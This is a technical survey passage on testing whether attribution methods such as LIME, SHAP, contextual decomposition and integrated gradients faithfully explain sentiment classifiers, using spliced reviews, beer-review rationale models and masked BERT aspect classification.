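Poerner and colleagues accept that readers should treat the absolute accuracies with caution but consider the comparisons valid. That seems right for a gap as wide as that between 0.57 and 0.92, since both methods explained the same network on the same kind of text. A gap of three points is harder to interpret, because a method could gain that much by favoring words that usually sound positive, whether or not the network relied on them.

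The networks were highly accurate on ordinary reviews, so they probably mostly used the right sentences, but splices are unlike anything in their training data. The only safeguard was to discard splices whose predicted class matched none of the words' labels, which removed fewer than 0.1% of them. *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) adapted the test by mixing a question's facts with unrelated facts. Its filter was stricter, keeping only questions that the model still answered correctly from the mixture. A correct answer makes it more probable that the model used the right facts, but doesn't prove it.

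The test counts only the top word, so it covers very little of a heat map. A method could score *excellent* at +1 and *disaster* at +0.9 in favor of the same positive prediction and still get a hit. Poerner and colleagues show a splice on which LRP and LIMSSE both get a hit, although LRP concentrates the relevance on fewer words and looks cleaner. A diner reading the explanation of a real mixed review would also want to know whether the complaint has the right sign, which the test doesn't measure.

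Splices also lack the connections that make mixed reviews difficult, because their sentences come from unrelated reviews and aren't connected by a word like *but*. This suits LIMSSE, whose substrings are at most six words long. "The music was loud but the waiters were friendly" has 39 substrings of up to six words, and only one of them, "loud but the waiters were friendly", contains both opinions. If the complaint cancelled the praise, LIMSSE would have very little chance of detecting it. In a separate test by Poerner and colleagues, networks used the words before a verb to predict whether it would be singular or plural, which can depend on a distant subject. When the prediction was correct, LIMSSE's top word was the subject in only 62% to 67% of cases, compared with 86% to 91% for LRP.

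### Separating a phrase from its context

Praise and complaint can also conflict within a few words. "Used to be my favorite" is a complaint, but *favorite* is normally a strong sign of praise. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) proposed contextual decomposition to find out how an LSTM handles such phrases. The method divides the network's output between a chosen word or phrase and everything else.

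An LSTM maintains a memory as it processes the text, and updates it at every word. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, multiply the old memory and the new input to control how much of each remains. After the last word, $T$, the network multiplies its final state $h_T$ by a matrix $W$ to get the class scores. Contextual decomposition writes that state as a sum:

$$h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W\beta_T + W\gamma_T)$$

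The first part, $\beta_T$, comes from the chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma_T$ includes everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, which contributes to the prediction like a term in a logistic regression.

To arrive at these two parts, the algorithm splits the memory and the state at each step of the text. The gates complicate this because they multiply quantities that already depend on both the phrase and its context. Let a gate be $a + b$, where $a$ comes from the phrase and $b$ from the context, and let the new input be $c + d$ in the same way. Then

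$$(a+b)(c+d) = \underbrace{ac}_{\text{to } \beta} + \underbrace{ad + bc + bd}_{\text{to } \gamma}$$

The product of two phrase terms goes to the phrase, as does the product of a phrase term and one of the network's constant terms. Any product that includes a context term goes to the remainder. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because doing so did not improve their results, so some influence of the context remains in $\beta_T$.

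The network also passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Contextual decomposition handles this by averaging each term's effect over all the orders of adding the terms, as a Shapley value does. With two terms, the first one's share is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

If the phrase contributes $y_1 = 1$ and the context $y_2 = -2$, the output is $\tanh(-1)$, or about −0.76. The phrase's share is +0.48 and the context's is −1.24, so the phrase keeps a positive share even though the output is negative.

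Because the mixed products go to the remainder, $W\beta_T$ resembles a word's pure effect in the two-word models. Occlusion scores and Shapley values also include joint effects, so they can differ sharply from $W\beta_T$ on the phrases that interested Murdoch and colleagues.

### Searching for dissent

Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM on 560,000 Yelp reviews, and it misclassified 4.6% of the test reviews. They scored the sentiment of phrases with a second model, a logistic regression on short word sequences, which had an error rate of 5.7%. They then searched for phrases of at most five words that had a strong sentiment (a regression score above 1.5 or below −1.5) but contained a subphrase with a strong opposite sentiment. For example, "used to be my favorite" is negative but contains the positive word *favorite*.

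Murdoch and colleagues compared the scores of positive subphrases inside negative phrases with those of negative subphrases inside positive phrases. If a method captures these contradictions, the first group should have mostly positive scores and the second mostly negative ones. The two distributions were clearly separate for contextual decomposition but nearly identical for gradient times input, integrated gradients, leave-one-out (another name for occlusion) and cell decomposition, an earlier method for LSTMs. They show this result only in plots and don't quantify the separation for each method. For *favorite* itself, they report that the older methods gave highly negative or neutral scores, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative.

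Murdoch and colleagues do give figures for a related test on longer passages. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) consists of film reviews of 2 to 52 words in which annotators labelled individual phrases as well as whole reviews. Murdoch and colleagues looked for passages that made up between one and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the whole review. One review first praises the actress Robin Tunney, then calls her choices hard to understand. They measured separation with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap in the expected direction between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if there is no such gap and 1 if the groups don't overlap.

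The table also includes a simpler check, the correlation between a method's scores for single words and the logistic regression's weights.

| Method | Separation of opposed passages, SST | Correlation for single words, SST | Correlation for single words, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
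| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Integrated gradients had the second-highest correlation for single words on SST but gave 87% of the positive passages a negative score. Cell decomposition scored the negative passages, as a group, higher than the positive ones. Gradient times input had the lowest correlation for single words but was second best at separating positive from negative passages. Agreement with a word's usual sentiment is evidently a poor guide to how a method scores text that contradicts the rest of the review.

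According to Murdoch and colleagues, the older scores fail because document-level information enters them in complex ways. Every passage in this test comes from a review of the opposite sentiment. If a score partly reflects the sentiment of the whole review, it will be too low for positive passages and too high for negative ones. The two distributions then move towards each other, and they cross if this influence is strong enough.

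These results seem at odds with those from splicing, where Poerner and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.84 for integrated gradients and 0.92 for cell decomposition on the LSTM. The two tests used different networks and texts, and they also examined different evidence. In the splicing test, one word that supports the predicted class is enough for a hit, whereas the SST test examines the passage that contradicts the prediction. A method can do well on the evidence for a prediction and still misrepresent the evidence against it, such as the complaint in a favorable restaurant review.

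The separation statistic compares the order of scores, not their signs, so two groups could separate perfectly even if every score were positive. The comparison with integrated gradients depended on unusual settings. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of periods as the baseline, rescaled the scores within each review, and excluded about 6% of the Yelp samples because numerical problems made the scores unusable.

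### A phrase's usual sentiment and its role in context

A more basic problem with using a phrase's ordinary sentiment as the right answer is that the labels don't show what the LSTM did with the phrase in that sentence. The Yelp labels came from a different model and the SST labels from human annotators.

An LSTM could score a neutral text 0, *favorite* alone +2, "used to be my" alone −1, and the whole phrase "used to be my favorite" −3. The last score might be so low because, in the training data, people who had lost a favorite place were angrier than people who had merely stopped going somewhere. Deleting *favorite* from the whole phrase raises the score from −3 to −1, so the word's occlusion score is −2. Its Shapley value is 0, the average of +2 and −2, and its pure effect is +2.

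All three scores would be correct for this network. Murdoch and colleagues count a negative or neutral score for *favorite* against the older methods, but that score could accurately describe the word's role in the complaint. Their search is good evidence that contextual decomposition recovers the sentiment a phrase has by itself. It is much weaker evidence that the other methods are unfaithful, because nobody removed or replaced the words that contradicted their surroundings to see how the LSTM's output changed.

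However, contextual decomposition can supply the missing part of the explanation if the user also computes the joint effect. Murdoch and colleagues did this for negations such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negated from the score of the whole phrase. The resulting interactions fell into two distinct groups, according to whether the negation made the phrase positive or negative. Leave-one-out can also produce interaction scores, but its groups overlapped noticeably around zero.

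In the invented example, the interaction between *favorite* and the other words is −3 − 2 + 1 = −4. A heat map showing only the +2 for *favorite* would suggest that the word softened the complaint, although in this network it made the complaint harsher.

### Scores with the wrong sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked signs against the network's own response, without assuming anything about what a phrase normally means. They take the word $x^*$ whose score $w(x^*)$ is largest in absolute value, remove it, and measure how the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$ changes:

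$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{violation} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,w(x^*)\cdot \Delta C < 0\,\big]$$

If the score is positive, removing the word should lower the probability, which makes $\Delta C$ positive. A violation occurs when the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For example, if *loud* has the highest positive score in the explanation of a positive rating, but removing it raises the probability of that rating, the heat map shows the wrong direction for its most prominent word.

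Liu and colleagues ran the test on six tasks, including five-level sentiment classification on SST and Yelp. The sentiment classifiers were LSTMs and CNNs, each with one of two kinds of attention. They removed words in three ways (deleting them, replacing them with a mask, and setting their attention weights to zero) and averaged the results.

On Yelp they compared raw attention with three versions that bring in the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight.

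| Score | Violations on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Attention | 31% |
| Attention × absolute value of gradient | 15% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% |

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a word as evidence against the prediction. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a mixed Yelp review that contains "good service" and "horrible garbage". The network classified the review as negative, and raw attention gave both phrases the same sign.

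They conclude that identifying a word's direction is crucial, but their figures also support another explanation, that the size of the gradient helps to choose the top word. Attention times the absolute value of the gradient is never negative, like raw attention, yet it had half as many violations. Adding only the sign to attention gave about the same improvement, and using both the size and the sign removed nearly all the violations.

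An unsigned score can get 85% of the signs right because the most influential word in a review usually supports the predicted class, so assuming a positive sign is a good guess. This assumption should fail more often when praise and complaint are evenly matched, but Liu and colleagues report only an average over all reviews. If mixed reviews are rare in the data, the rate among them could be much higher than the 2% average for attention times gradient.

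Liu and colleagues present the individual SST results as charts. Averaged over all tasks and the non-transformer attention models, the violation rates were 31% for raw attention, 12% for gradient times input, 10% for integrated gradients and 7% for attention times gradient, compared with 43% for random scores. With almost every method, violations became more common on both SST and Yelp as the classifiers got more layers.

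The transformers in the study, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about pictures rather than classifying sentiment. Gradient times input had a 50% violation rate on them, slightly worse than the 47% for random scores, and the best method had 21%. These rates don't transfer to reviews, but they are a reason not to assume that a method whose scores have reliable signs on a shallow classifier will also have reliable signs on a deeper one.

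When Liu and colleagues grouped explanations for LXMERT by how often they violated the test, the groups had very similar scores on two standard measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both measures remove or retain many words at once, so a wrong sign on the top word can go undetected.

The test nevertheless defines the right sign only by the effect of removing a single word from the complete text. In the two-word model with an interaction of +4, *loud* has a Shapley value of −1.5, but deleting it lowers the output by 0.5. If that output were the network's confidence, the test would record a violation even though the Shapley value is correct. Some of the violations by integrated gradients could be of this kind. Attention times gradient has an advantage in the test because it estimates what happens when a word's attention weight falls to zero, which is one of the test's three forms of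 removal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring changes in confidence is a limitation, and that biases in a model can affect which explanations count as violations.

The test also counts a tiny change in probability as much as a large one, and it checks only the word with the largest score. In a mixed review, a lower-ranked word may be the strongest opinion on the other side. If a network rates the restaurant negatively and *loud* has the largest score, the test would miss a wrong sign on *friendly*.

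*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids mixed sentences in its test of attributions to features inside a language model. It deletes a sentiment word from each film-review sentence, expecting that removing a positive word will lower the model's preference for a positive label. Each sentence must contain exactly one word from a list of positive and negative terms, because a second would still carry sentiment after the first was deleted. This rule gives each deletion a clear expected direction, but it excludes any sentence with both a listed word of praise and a listed word of complaint.

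## Beer reviews in which some words are known to be unused

The tests on spliced reviews and contradictory phrases depend on assumptions about which words a network used. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these assumptions by testing attribution methods on a type of model that first chooses some words and then bases its prediction on those alone.

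Camburu and colleagues used about 100,000 reviews from BeerAdvocate, a beer website. Reviewers rate appearance, aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) separately, so one review can praise the aroma and criticize the palate. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained a separate model for each aspect.

Each of these select-then-predict models, a design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, has two parts. A selector reads the whole review $x$ and picks a set of words $S_x$. A predictor then receives only those words and outputs the rating:

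$$m(x) = \text{pred}(S_x), \qquad S_x = \text{sel}(x)$$

The selector and predictor are both recurrent convolutional networks, trained together on the ratings without labels showing which words to select. Training penalizes the selector for picking many words and for picking scattered ones. In the reviews that Camburu and colleagues kept for their test, the selectors picked an average of 9 to 17 words out of roughly 140 to 150. The predictor never receives the other words, so an explanation that ranks one of them first looks plainly wrong.

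### How an unselected word can still matter

The selector has read the whole review, however, so its choice of words can itself pass on information about the rest. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake, and give the example of a model with these rules:

| The review contains | Selected word | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | *very* | 1 |
| "not good" | *not* | 0.1 |
| *good* without either | *good* | 0.8 |
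| none of these | none | 0.5 |

For "The movie was very good", the predictor receives only *very*. The selector picks *very* only when *good* follows it, so the rating of 1 also depends on *good*. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless describes the design as guaranteeing that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

To remove handshakes, Camburu and colleagues run the selector a second time, on the selected words alone, and keep a review only if the selection stays the same:

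$$S_{S_x} = S_x$$

In the example, the selector picks nothing when it receives only *very*, and the rating falls to 0.5, so the review is excluded. If the selection stays the same, removing all the unselected words doesn't change the model's rating, and Camburu and colleagues conclude that those words contribute nothing.

Passing this check doesn't quite show that the unselected words were unused, because the check removes them all at once. Suppose a selector picks *the* if the review contains *awful*. Otherwise it picks the full stop, or *the* if there is no full stop. The predictor treats *the* as negative and a full stop as positive. From "The taste was awful." the selector picks *the*, so the rating is negative. Given *the* alone, it picks *the* again, so the review passes and *awful* is counted as unused. But deleting only *awful* makes the selector pick the full stop, which changes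 the rating to positive.

In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) recognizes that unselected words can cancel each other out. She suggests also deleting each unselected word separately, which would catch *awful*, but leaves this for future work. The number of such cases among the beer reviews is therefore unknown. They could be more common in mixed reviews.

### Counting the errors

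The test also needs words that definitely mattered. A selected word may be mere filler that the selector included to keep the selection in one piece. Camburu and colleagues call a selected word $s$ clearly relevant if deleting it from the selection changes the rating by at least 0.1:

$$|\,\text{pred}(S_x \setminus \{s\}) - \text{pred}(S_x)\,| \geq 0.1$$

On the rescaled ratings, 0.1 is one step. The reviews that passed both checks contained only 1.2 to 1.3 clearly relevant words on average.

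A faithful ranking should place every clearly relevant word above every unselected word. The test ignores the order of the remaining selected words, since their importance is uncertain. Camburu and colleagues measure three things:

- how often the top-ranked word is an unselected one
- how often at least one unselected word ranks above a clearly relevant word
- how many unselected words, on average, rank above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant word

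The test covered LIME, SHAP and L2X. L2X trains a second network to pick a fixed number of words that together carry the most information about the model's output.

| Aspect | Method | Top word unselected | At least one misranking | Average misranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| Appearance | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| Appearance | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
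| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| Aroma | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| Aroma | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
| Palate | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
| Palate | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

About nine in ten words were unselected, so a random ranking would put an unselected word first about 90% of the time. All three methods did far better, but for aroma, LIME still ranked an unselected word first in about one review in seven. On every aspect, SHAP had the fewest reviews with a misranking.

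SHAP's average of 9.25 misranked words for palate is hard to believe. Only 9.20% of the palate reviews had any misranking, so those reviews would have to average about 100 misranked words each. The standard deviation would then be at least 29, but Camburu and colleagues report 9.70, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

In one palate review, *gorgeous* was the only relevant word the model used. LIME and SHAP both ranked *mouthfeel* and *lacing* (the foam that a beer leaves on the glass) as the top two words, although the selector had picked neither. L2X left *gorgeous* out of its top 13 words. *Mouthfeel* is practically a synonym for palate, so a person checking the heat map would probably have approved of it. L2X's top words included *taste* and *mouthfeel*, and Camburu and colleagues similarly note that human judges could have considered its top words correct if they assumed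 that the model behaved sensibly.

### Additive and selective explanations

It is debatable whether the test is fair to LIME and SHAP. Both give additive explanations, which divide the output among all the words, but the test is meant for selective explanations, which pick out a small set of words that determines the output.

Camburu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that outputs 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise, it outputs 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these.

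| Review | Output | Selective explanation | Additive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | *nice* | *nice* 0.4, *good* 0.3 |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | *very*, *good* | *good* 0.417, *nice* 0.367, *very* 0.116 |

In the first review, *good* gets 0.3 because the model would have relied on it if *nice* had been missing. In the second, *nice* outranks *very*, although the model's output for the full sentence comes from "very good". The additive scores are correct Shapley values, but if a select-then-predict model followed these rules and selected only *very* and *good*, ranking *nice* above *very* would still count as a mistake in the beer test.

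Something similar could have happened in the palate review. LIME and SHAP run the whole model on partial reviews, and the selector chooses words again for each one. If it picks *mouthfeel* whenever *gorgeous* is missing, *mouthfeel* can affect the average output without affecting the rating of the complete review. Some of the scores counted as errors in the table may therefore correctly measure a word's average effect across partial reviews.

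Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly target additive methods. They included LIME and SHAP because both are popular and researchers already compare them with selective methods. This mismatch can't explain all the errors, since L2X is selective and did worse than SHAP on eight of the nine measures and worse than LIME on five. L2X was also at a disadvantage, because the user has to set how many words it picks. Camburu and colleagues chose 23 words for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate, the average numbers that human annotators had highlighted, but the models had selected only about 17, 11 and 9.

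In her thesis, Camburu suggests another reason LIME and SHAP may have done well. The reviews may contain few redundant words like *nice*, or the selector may pick the redundant words too. In either case, the test would be fair to both kinds of explanation. She proposes running the model on the unselected words alone. If the output differs from the output for an empty baseline, some unselected word could have affected the rating without the selected words. She did not include this check in the test.

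The thesis also applies the distinction to mixed reviews, using invented models that score sentiment from −1 to 1. One model rates only the smell and assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3, entirely because of *peculiar*. The Shapley values are −0.29 for *smell*, +0.26 for *Tastes*, −0.14 for *horrible* and −0.13 for *peculiar*. *Horrible* has a more negative value than *peculiar* because, in partial texts without *Tastes*, the model assigns *horrible* to the smell, the nearest remaining aspect.

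An off-target word can therefore get a substantial score even if an aspect model keeps the two opinions separate in the full review. Camburu treats this as an artefact of removing words. The score reflects how the model behaves when *Tastes* is missing, but anyone using it to find out whether the complaint about the taste lowered this smell rating would get the wrong answer.

Selective explanations, by contrast, can omit words that the model used. Another of Camburu's models adds up the opinions in "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", with +1 for the appearance, +0.6 for the smell and −0.6 for the taste. The total is 1, and *amazing* and *appearance* are enough to produce it, so the smallest sufficient explanation omits both the praise for the smell and the complaint about the taste. The Shapley values include *good* at 0.40 and *bad* at −0.23, but they don't show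 that the two opinions cancel exactly. She concludes that neither explanation reflects this model's reasoning well.

### The reviews left after pruning

The two checks removed most of the reviews.

| Aspect | Dropped because the second selection differed | Dropped from the rest for lack of a clearly relevant word | Reviews left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 15.9% | 73.2% | 20,508 |
| Aroma | 72.0% | 58.0% | 7,621 |
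| Palate | 39.2% | 66.5% | 16,494 |

Together, the checks kept about 23% of the appearance reviews, 20% of the palate reviews and 12% of the aroma reviews. A review also drops out if the selector just omits *the* or *a* the second time, so the 72.0% for aroma is not the proportion of handshakes. According to Camburu's thesis, the model's predictions often differed very little even when the selections differed.

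The second check favors reviews in which a single word has a large effect. If a reviewer calls the aroma both *rich* and *wonderful*, deleting either word may hardly change the rating, in which case the check excludes the review. A single decisive word should be easier for an attribution method to find, so the error rates could be higher on ordinary reviews. Camburu and colleagues also don't report separate results for mixed reviews, so their figures don't show whether a complaint about the palate makes a good aroma rating harder to explain.

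The study did not test any gradient-based methods. Gradient times input would have had an unfair advantage, because a tiny change in an unselected word's embedding normally leaves the selection unchanged, so the derivative and the word's score are both zero. Integrated gradients could still make mistakes, because it also uses versions of the review whose embeddings are moved partway toward a baseline, and the selector might pick different words from those.

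### Planting the only useful words

Researchers can also control which words predict the label by altering the training data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly labeled 12,000 BeerAdvocate reviews positive or negative. They then changed every article to *the* in the reviews labeled positive and to *a* in those labeled negative. Opinions about the beer no longer predicted the label, so a model could be highly accurate only by using the articles.

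An LSTM with attention classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs). Attention weights therefore barely indicated which words the model depended on. This may be partly because an LSTM's representation of each word also contains information about its neighbors, so attention to the word after *the* can pass on information about *the*.

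Zhou and colleagues also trained select-then-predict models, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version of the test, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review and were random in the other. Some models then selected random articles and missed useful ones. The fact that a model selected a word is therefore weak evidence that its predictor used the word, which supports Camburu and colleagues' decision to require a measured effect of at least 0.1. Zhou and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and gradients only on photographs of birds, so their results do not show how those methods would handle the planted articles.

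### When one aspect predicts another

Beers with a good aroma also tend to get good ratings for palate. A selector meant to explain the aroma rating can therefore pick the sentence about palate, and the predictor can still get the aroma rating right. The usual training objective encourages this because it rewards selecting whichever words best predict the rating.

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simplified example in which comments on the smell, comments on the palate and the overall verdict each predict the smell rating correctly 90% of the time. Only the comments on the smell explain the rating, but training does not make the selector more likely to choose them. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by training on subsets of reviews in which the aspect ratings were less correlated.

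Chang and colleagues instead chose 10,000 training reviews with highly correlated ratings. They compared a standard selector with their own method, INVRAT, which divides the training reviews into groups with different degrees of correlation. INVRAT penalizes a selection if a predictor given both the selected words and the group can do better than one given only the words.

The simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose 60% of the beers in a second group have positive smell comments, instead of 50%. The smell comments remain 90% reliable, but a positive overall verdict now predicts a positive smell rating 92.6% of the time, and a negative verdict predicts a negative rating only 86.7% of the time. Knowing the group therefore improves predictions based on the overall verdict but not those based on the smell comments.

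To evaluate the selections, Chang and colleagues used about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the aspect that each sentence discussed. The F1 score combines the share of selected words that fall in the right sentences with the share of those sentences that the selection covers. These are the results for selections of 20 words:

| Aspect | Standard: accuracy | Standard: F1 | INVRAT: accuracy | INVRAT: F1 |
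|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 77.70% | 12.31 | 81.30% | 53.48 |
| Aroma | 78.85% | 34.25 | 81.90% | 42.62 |
| Palate | 77.10% | 21.60 | 80.45% | 48.00 |

The standard model for appearance predicted almost 78% of the ratings in the validation set correctly, yet fewer than 14% of its selected words came from sentences about appearance. INVRAT was only slightly more accurate but selected far more of the text about appearance. But with selections of 30 words, nearly three quarters of the words it picked for palate came from sentences about something else.

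*Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) gives an example in which a standard selector selected the same words for aroma as for palate, while INVRAT selected the wrong words for palate and taste. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) reports a test of a later causal method on reviews with added punctuation that was strongly correlated with the rating. The method still selected 37.9% of the added marks for aroma and 3.0% for palate, whereas a standard selector always selected them.

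The F1 score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and Chang and colleagues accept that the standard selections may accurately reflect the model's behaviour. INVRAT trains a different model that relies more on the right aspect, so its better agreement with people is not evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

A model can also learn to use irrelevant words when the dataset contains no misleading correlation. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each beer review, without rewarding it for helping to predict the aroma rating. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, but did much worse on new reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly. Liu, Niu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little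 real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns produced by the selection. The 58% may understate the sentiment in the fragments, since the second predictor was not trained on text with 90% of the words missing.

They also show a positive review of a beer's appearance from which a standard selector picked only a full stop. They admit that they cherry-picked this example, but it resembles the behaviour of the invented selector that responds to *awful* by not picking the full stop. If a selector picks the full stop only in positive reviews, the predictor can get the rating right without receiving any words about the beer.

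## A BERT aspect classifier tested by masking

The beer experiments used specially built models and left out gradient-based methods. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, tested a gradient-based method and LIME on an ordinary aspect model, a BERT classifier fine-tuned on consumer reviews. Using human markings of the words that express each opinion, they hid either the opinion on the target aspect or every opinion in the sentence, and measured the difference.

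The reviews come from SemEval 2016, a public competition, and cover restaurants and laptops. The restaurant set has 2,000 training sentences and 676 test sentences, and the laptop set has 2,500 and 808. About 15% of the sentences have labels for more than one aspect, such as "I love where it is located but the service leaves much to be desired", which is positive about the location and negative about the service.

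The classifier takes one sentence and a question such as "What do you think of the QUALITY of FOOD?", and outputs positive, negative or neutral. A sentence with two labelled aspects appears twice in the data, each time with a different question. When its two opinions conflict, the classifier has to use the question to determine which one to label. Wagner and Foster trained 12 copies from different random starting points and averaged the results.

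### Three ways of choosing words

The gradient-based method is a version of gradient times input:

$$\phi_t = \left\| e_t \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_t} \right\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss for the class that the classifier predicted, and $\odot$ multiplies the embedding and the gradient element by element. The score is the Euclidean length of the resulting vector rather than the sum of its elements, which removes the sign. Products of +3 and +1 score 3.2, and so do products of −3 and −1. Products of +3 and −3 would cancel in a sum, but here they score 4.2. Wagner and Foster also tried integrated gradients, which did no better.

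For LIME, Wagner and Foster ran the classifier on 10,000 randomly masked copies of each sentence. The number of masked words was equally likely to be anything from zero to the whole sentence. A large sample makes sense because LIME's scores vary with the random copies, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists stability among the method's known problems. The LIME runs took 93 days of GPU time, compared with less than nine for training all the classifiers. Wagner and Foster used the absolute value of each word's weight for the predicted class, so that words opposing the prediction would also count as influential.

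They turned each ranking into rationales containing the top 25%, 50% or 75% of the words. For the nine words about the music and the waiters, the shortest rationale would have two words.

The human markings come from Kaljahi and Foster (2018), whose annotators marked the span of words expressing the sentiment towards each aspect. In "The display is good quality", the span is "good quality". If a sentence expresses no opinion, as in "We had lunch in that restaurant last week", the span is empty. Wagner and Foster call these spans sentiment expressions and treat them as human rationales.

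### Retraining on masked sentences

The simplest test of a rationale is to mask all the other words and run the classifier again, but the classifier may then fail because the masked sentence is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem can be for images. Their classifier labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant value. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

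Their solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), is to alter the training and test data in the same way and train a new model. Wagner and Foster first used the original classifier to explain every sentence. They then masked the sentences in the training, development and test sets according to those explanations, and trained a new BERT classifier on the result. They never masked the question. Sufficiency then depends on how well the new classifier does with only the rationale, and comprehensiveness on how badly it does without it. (Soft masking, which only partly hides a word, is another response to the problem of unnatural input.)

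Repeated information makes ROAR harder to interpret. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might use only *great*, and a faithful explanation would then rank it first. But once *great* is masked, a retrained model can use *liked* and remain accurate, which makes the explanation look unfaithful. To address this, they mask some words, retrain, explain the new model, and repeat. They used this recursive version to compare four methods on eight datasets with LSTM and RoBERTa models. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the ranking depended on both the model and the task. Wagner and Foster used the original version.

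### How much the selected words were worth

The classifier was right 84.6% of the time with the full sentence. It was still right 69.3% of the time with every word of the review masked, because it could use the question and the length of the sentence. Always answering "positive" would have been right 65.8% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, in percent.

| Share of words in the rationale | LIME words only | Gradient words only | Random words only | Without LIME words | Without gradient words | Without random words |
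|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.6 | 79.3 | 72.2 | 69.3 | 75.1 | 80.8 |
| 50% | 83.8 | 83.5 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 76.3 |
| 75% | 84.1 | 84.5 | 81.2 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 71.9 |

The classifier's accuracy is 84.6% with the full review and 69.3% without it, a gain of 15.3 points. Keeping only the quarter of the words that LIME ranks highest recovers 87% of that gain, compared with 65% for the gradient's top quarter and 19% for a random quarter. With half the words, LIME and the gradient are almost equal.

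Removing the top-ranked words separates the two methods more clearly. A new classifier given the sentence without LIME's top quarter of words did only as well as one that saw no words at all. Without the gradient method's top quarter, accuracy was 75.1%, so that method had ranked some informative words too low. Wagner and Foster conclude that both methods produce faithful rationales and that LIME's are more comprehensive.

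### Opinions about another aspect

The experiments with the human markings are the most relevant to mixed reviews. Wagner and Foster masked either the target expression or everything except it. They also masked either all the marked expressions in a sentence, whatever aspect they were about, or everything except those expressions.

| What the classifier could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 84.6% |
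| Target expression only | 90.1% |
| All expressions, but no other words | 87.5% |
| Everything except the target expression | 78.1% |
| Everything except the marked expressions | 72.8% |
| No words | 69.3% |

The classifier was still 8.8 points better with the target expression hidden than with no words. Hiding the off-target expressions as well removed 5.3 of those points. Wagner and Foster explain this with the sentence "Great food and the prices are very reasonable". If the question is about the food and *great* is masked, "very reasonable" still suggests the right answer, because people who like the prices often like the food too.

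Off-target opinions had the opposite effect when the classifier could also read the target expression, lowering accuracy from 90.1% to 87.5%. Adding the rest of the sentence lowered it further, to 84.6%. Wagner and Foster take this as a sign that the full classifier does not rely only on the target expression. Using the other opinions helps when they agree with the target expression and hurts when they conflict with it, as in the sentence about the location and the service.

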